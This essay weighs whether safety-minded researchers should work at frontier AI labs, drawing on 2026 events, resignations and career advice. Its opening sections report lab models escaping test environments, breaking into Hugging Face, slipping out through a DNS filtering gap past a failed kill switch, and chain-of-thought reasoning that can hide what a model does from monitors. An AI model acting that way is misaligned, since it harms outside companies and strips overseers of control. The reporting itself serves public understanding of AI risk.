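OpenAI has a better record on pausing than its 2023 promise would suggest. In July 2026 some of its models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed the work in stages. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller experiments.

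OpenAI gave two main reasons for the pause, the break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". The break-in was clearly the immediate cause, but staff may also have mattered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, as arguing that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman does not work at OpenAI, and the company was unlikely to announce that it had stopped training to keep its employees, so the influence of staff remains a plausible guess.

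If he is right, the pause is not clear evidence for either staying or leaving, since the employees who stayed had influence partly because others had left. With a hundred refusals, the hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers would lose about eleven days a year, while OpenAI gave up two weeks of one kind of training in a single pause.

The pause delayed the release of powerful models only briefly. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and within days it revealed that a stronger unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' most famous open problems. OpenAI had also delayed a release, on a small scale, in 2019, when it withheld its language model GPT-2 and then released it in full months later. According to Fortune (2025), some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt.

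Fortune also reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Permanently deactivating a model is a bigger sacrifice than delaying it. But OpenAI has not named the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up something valuable or an experiment it was about to replace.

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused again, and did not train or evaluate its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of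 an order. Staff had spent August tightening network isolation, which may have limited the damage, but the gap was not discovered until the model got through it.

Monitoring has weaknesses too. Part of OpenAI's system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Fortune (2026) noted research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what the model is doing. Pachocki said OpenAI knew about the problem and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

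Safety cases are the change that most resembles what people hope to achieve from inside. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as aviation's. By November it had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Safety researchers presumably wrote much of this, and it could remain in place after they leave. Judging by its published accounts, however, OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

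In August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) describes a narrower halt, in which Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and resumed them by the end of the month with stronger isolation and live monitoring.

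So the lab with the stronger safety brand paused less, perhaps because its safeguards were better. But thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some uncomfortable episodes that the report covers, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders cannot tell whether better safeguards were the reason by counting pauses, because a company with excellent controls and a company with a relaxed attitude would both pause rarely. They also don't usually hear when a safety team talks its managers out of a risky training run or fails to stop one.

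### Outside testers, laws and a joint pause

Labs have given some outsiders access. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a red-teamer, someone who plays the attacker to find weaknesses, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could get out of control. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Those were better terms than METR got from Anthropic in October. Because all four companies joined the same pilot, it is hard to say that any of them copied Anthropic, though believers in a race to the top might count the wide participation as a success.

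Governments have caused some changes more directly. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Such laws also help employees who want more caution, because a manager can dismiss a colleague's opinion more easily than a legal requirement. But the US federal government was pushing against more caution, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause because China would not.

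Employees can probably win only limited changes without a common rule for all labs. The New Republic argues that a company that tried to stop would lose staff to competitors and face lawsuits from investors. Altman seems to accept part of this. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told an all-hands meeting in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The discussion followed resignations, public warnings and security incidents, so it is hard to credit any one of them. In the same period, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers.

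OpenAI later put forward a more detailed plan, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), for labs to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The company argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. This is close to what Leahy said Amodei should tell the president, except that Leahy wanted the labs to stop, while OpenAI would let them continue under certain conditions. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold would lie or how a lab would pass, and its rivals could agree to a version that every current model passes.

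## What people who left or stayed report, and the case for career capital

A researcher who doubts that anyone can change a lab from inside may still want to work at one for a few years to build career capital to use elsewhere. Career capital is the skills, reputation, contacts and savings from a job that make later work more effective.

### What a lab job is worth later

A frontier lab offers plenty of career capital. Its researchers work on the strongest models, often months before outsiders see them, and get to know the people who will decide what companies do with AI. The lab's name impresses later employers, and a few years' pay can support someone through a long period of low-paid work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rates this as some of the best career capital that many people can get for AI safety. The charity thinks career capital matters most early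 on, when a person's work achieves little directly and they have many years left to use what they learn.

Some former lab staff have used their career capital well. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, once a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential report *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours cites both in *What should you do next?* and warns current lab staff that their rare expertise and influence "may disappear soon". Leahy gained similar career capital by building large models, but he did so outside the frontier labs.

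80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It recommends avoiding most jobs at AI labs, from building stronger models to marketing, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It is keener on safety research, policy and information security. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that the charity rewrote its 2023 advice because later events had made it more concerned about lab jobs. The new version discusses Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI and the resignations from the company's Superalignment team.

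The advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers experts, one about capabilities jobs and two follow-ups. The charity chose the respondents, and its review gives no tally of their answers, so the surveys are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

One anonymous respondent defended even capabilities jobs. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the respondent argued that one more researcher would add only about a six-thousandth to the field. The respondent thought a person who learned the field and later helped to lead it would benefit safety by much more than that.

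But a small share of a catastrophe can still be a lot of harm. Suppose that capabilities research raised the chance of human extinction by six percentage points. A six-thousandth of that is one chance in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Even if someone else would have done 90% of the same work, that leaves 8,000. The respondent could answer that a good safety researcher might prevent far more deaths, but that depends on what the person does later. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but it doesn't say the argument is never right.

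### How much time is left to use it

Career capital is worth less if there is little time to use it. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* suggests planning for a period of 4 to 15 years, because it expects unusually good opportunities to continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives. Over that period, it considers investing a year to become 30% more productive or influential "probably a good deal".

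This is only true if the period is long enough. Over 15 years, someone who spends the first year learning and is 30% more productive for the other 14 does the equivalent of 18.2 years' work. Over four years, the same person does the equivalent of 3.9 years' work, slightly less than if they had started at once. The break-even point is about four years and four months. If the year at the lab also does as much harm as a year of useful work does good, the break-even point rises to seven years and eight months.

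Leahy's premises leave even less time to use career capital, since he expects superhuman AI to follow AGI within months and kill everyone. On that view, training gained at a lab is useful only before AGI arrives. A 22-year-old who thinks AGI is decades away should reach a different answer, and 80,000 Hours does advise people under 24 to concentrate on career capital and people over 30 to use the skills they already have.

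### Pay, colleagues and changed minds

80,000 Hours counts character as part of career capital, so a job that improves a person's CV can still leave them worse off if it damages their judgement. Some people it consulted warned that lab staff may come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them. Money also makes it harder to leave, especially when shares vest gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic would have to file investor prospectuses before going public. A coming share sale gives staff another reason to delay leaving.

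Leahy's selection effect concerns which people a lab keeps, while 80,000 Hours describes how a lab could change the mind of someone who joined with good intentions. A careful applicant may find the second worry more alarming, since other people would notice the change before the applicant did.

Employees who leave a lab may also be unable to take their most useful knowledge with them. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post advising engineers against lab jobs, points out that staff who make an important alignment discovery may be under a strict agreement not to share it outside. OpenAI went further until May 2024, using financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, which would have made their inside knowledge nearly useless to the public.

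### Speeding up the race in the meantime

The reply closest to Leahy's own argument is that people who build career capital through capabilities work speed up the race while they learn. 80,000 Hours takes this concern seriously and advises, as a rule of thumb, against work whose main effect is to hasten very powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, though it allows exceptions.

In 2024 it also thought that refining a trained model sped up AI development less than training a larger one. That distinction looks weaker now, because the work OpenAI paused in August 2026 was reinforcement learning on models it had already trained. An applicant who takes a "post-training" job to avoid doing harm may be working on one of the more dangerous parts of the process.

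People can often learn similar skills outside the labs. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks, universities, nonprofit evaluators such as METR, and companies that make ordinary AI products. Some evaluators and government institutes test models before release, but they usually get less access than a lab's own staff, and governments can't match the pay. But a government or an independent evaluator may distrust an applicant who still owns shares in a lab. It would be hard to show that a lab's advantages outweigh this drawback for most people starting out.

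### Four resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He worked at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned that September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his statement, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

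That is very close to Leahy's description of the race, and Coxon had worked for two of the labs in it. But his request to other researchers was milder than Leahy's. He asked whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

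He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to. He decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year, in which he learned that some colleagues no longer expected governments to act in time. He planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell everyone, with no next job or further plan in mind.

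Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he was pessimistic about finding the political will to restrain AI while the public could not see the most advanced work, and that he would work to change this at METR. He said a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wanted stricter accident reporting and independent checks, and thought that even holding progress to its present pace could be a win. He blamed competition rather than Anthropic in particular, but thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an accident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

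David Robinson, who quit OpenAI after three and a half years, criticised how the company works from day to day. He had led work on its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for twelve major releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic in October. Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but he thought a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care. He wanted labs to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not outgrow its ability to manage them.

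Robinson's criticism could be entirely right without supporting Leahy's. A nuclear engineer wants a safer plant, and Leahy wants companies not to build one.

Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) comes closer to Leahy's view of safety-branded labs. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit around the end of August, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He had hundreds of conversations over the next three months with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and published the letter in late November.

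Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the technology and pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He thinks it also helped China, whose developers could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. He also gives the company a great deal of credit for publishing safety research, letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

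Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because the company justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that others would do it less responsibly. An employee who comes to trust OpenAI more must feel less comfortable about their own work. He wrote that he did not see how much this had affected his reasoning until he left. He now wants Anthropic to question the belief that its rivals are less responsible, because any agreement to slow down will require the labs to trust one another.

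Neither Coxon's statement nor Benton's mentions Leahy, so their resignations are not evidence that he persuaded anyone.

### Eight interviews

In October 2026 New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 retold the interviews at length in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026). Coxon was one of the eight. The others had left in different years, for reasons that did not always involve extinction. Some objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about people losing their jobs and wanted the change to be gentler on them.

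Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic. He said that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to see its competitors as evil. Both companies kept building stronger models. Coxon told Axios about "excessive paranoia" towards OpenAI and China, and Zarkesh calls Anthropic's views of both hawkish. Three former employees describing the same attitude is decent evidence that it exists, but much weaker evidence that it sped up the race.

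Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, used the term "moral debt" to describe how a lab gathers power now in order to do good later, but can always postpone the good as long as rivals keep going. He had tried to change OpenAI from inside, and found that its leaders were skilled at listening carefully, agreeing and then doing nothing. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he kept his shares in the end. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an organisation called AVERI to audit AI companies. Both men have built careers on what they learned at a lab, as a defender of lab jobs would predict.

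### People who stay

Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, backed Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic. Benton says Hubinger's public estimate of the extinction risk is sincere, and that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in it. Several other employees endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

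Researchers who stay have some power because they are hard to replace. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributed its positions to the progress of its technology, and Curi's sources said executives were also responding to a political backlash. The same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance of dissent had limits.

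People who defend staying give different reasons. In an online debate in 2025, one OpenAI employee was happy to speed up capabilities because they thought AI had only a tiny chance of killing everyone in the next few decades. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically hopeless. He believed he could do more good through his research and by influencing colleagues, and that he would lose some of that influence if he criticized loudly in public. He expected that no more than about 50 lab employees would ever publicly call for everyone to shut down. Curi reports that more than 1,000 have since backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", but that is a much milder request.

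An Anthropic capabilities researcher in the same debate agreed with much of Leahy's case. They thought that halting AI progress for decades would be far better than the present course, but that their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. They would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way. If many researchers privately think like this, each may be waiting for the others. This is a good reason for Leahy and Alfour's earlier demand that people say what they think, since researchers can't refuse together unless they know that others would too.

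People worried about advanced AI also continue to join the companies building it. Carlsmith (2025) had led research into the risks of advanced AI at a charitable funder, and announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude.

### Bengio's letter

The closest prominent parallel to Leahy's demand came from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In October 2026, he urged safety-minded staff to resign in a letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Like Leahy, he rejects the argument that America must build self-improving AI before China, or that one company must do so before another. He thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely,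 and that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough.

Bengio declines to judge researchers who stay, a very different tone from "You are the bad guy". He grants that they have real reasons, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. It would be hard for him to justify being harsh, since he admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was a university professor at the time, so leaving a lab does not guarantee that a researcher will avoid that kind of reasoning.

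Bengio also offers people another place to work, which *The Compendium* did not do for experienced engineers. His nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. But this means he is recruiting people to leave one AI project for another. Someone who accepted Leahy's argument would still want to know whether LawZero's research could help others build more powerful AI.

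### How far to trust the people who speak

Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon's statement had 159 million views within days. Much of its force came from his job. When a company warns that its product could end the world, people suspect marketing or an attempt to shape regulation. It is harder to suspect a researcher who has just given up his shares of either motive. This supports the case for career capital, because a graduate who had turned down the same job could have written the same statement and reached almost nobody.

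It would be a poor career plan, though. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that researchers had been quitting over safety for years without much notice. He thinks news of Coxon's resignation spread because the Hugging Face break-in and AI's advances in mathematics had already made the public nervous, and because Coxon had arranged a newspaper story beforehand. The next person to resign cannot count on the same timing or novelty.

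Lambert, who doesn't work at a frontier lab, considers Coxon sincere but doubts the judgement of people inside the labs, especially at Anthropic. He says they work with "a religious energy" and expect too much from self-improving AI. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. Zarkesh thinks life at Anthropic made him too comfortable with his work, while Lambert thinks it makes people too frightened of theirs. Both could be right, because a company can believe that it is building something terrifying and that it alone should build it.

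The people who speak publicly are also few and self-selected. Zarkesh himself says that not many people leave Anthropic. Contented employees have little reason to write essays, and New York Magazine is unlikely to interview someone who left quietly for a better salary. Giving up money, as Coxon did, is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that a person's forecast is right. These accounts are most reliable on what people saw themselves, such as how colleagues talked about rivals or how little time a safety team had between launches.

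Benton, Robinson, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Leung all worked on safety, policy or governance, and that was enough to make them useful outside the labs. Coxon and Zarkesh did capabilities work, and Coxon's years of pretraining work added to his authority. But most of these careers support taking a safety or policy job at a lab, and they give little support to someone who wants to spend three years making the models stronger first.
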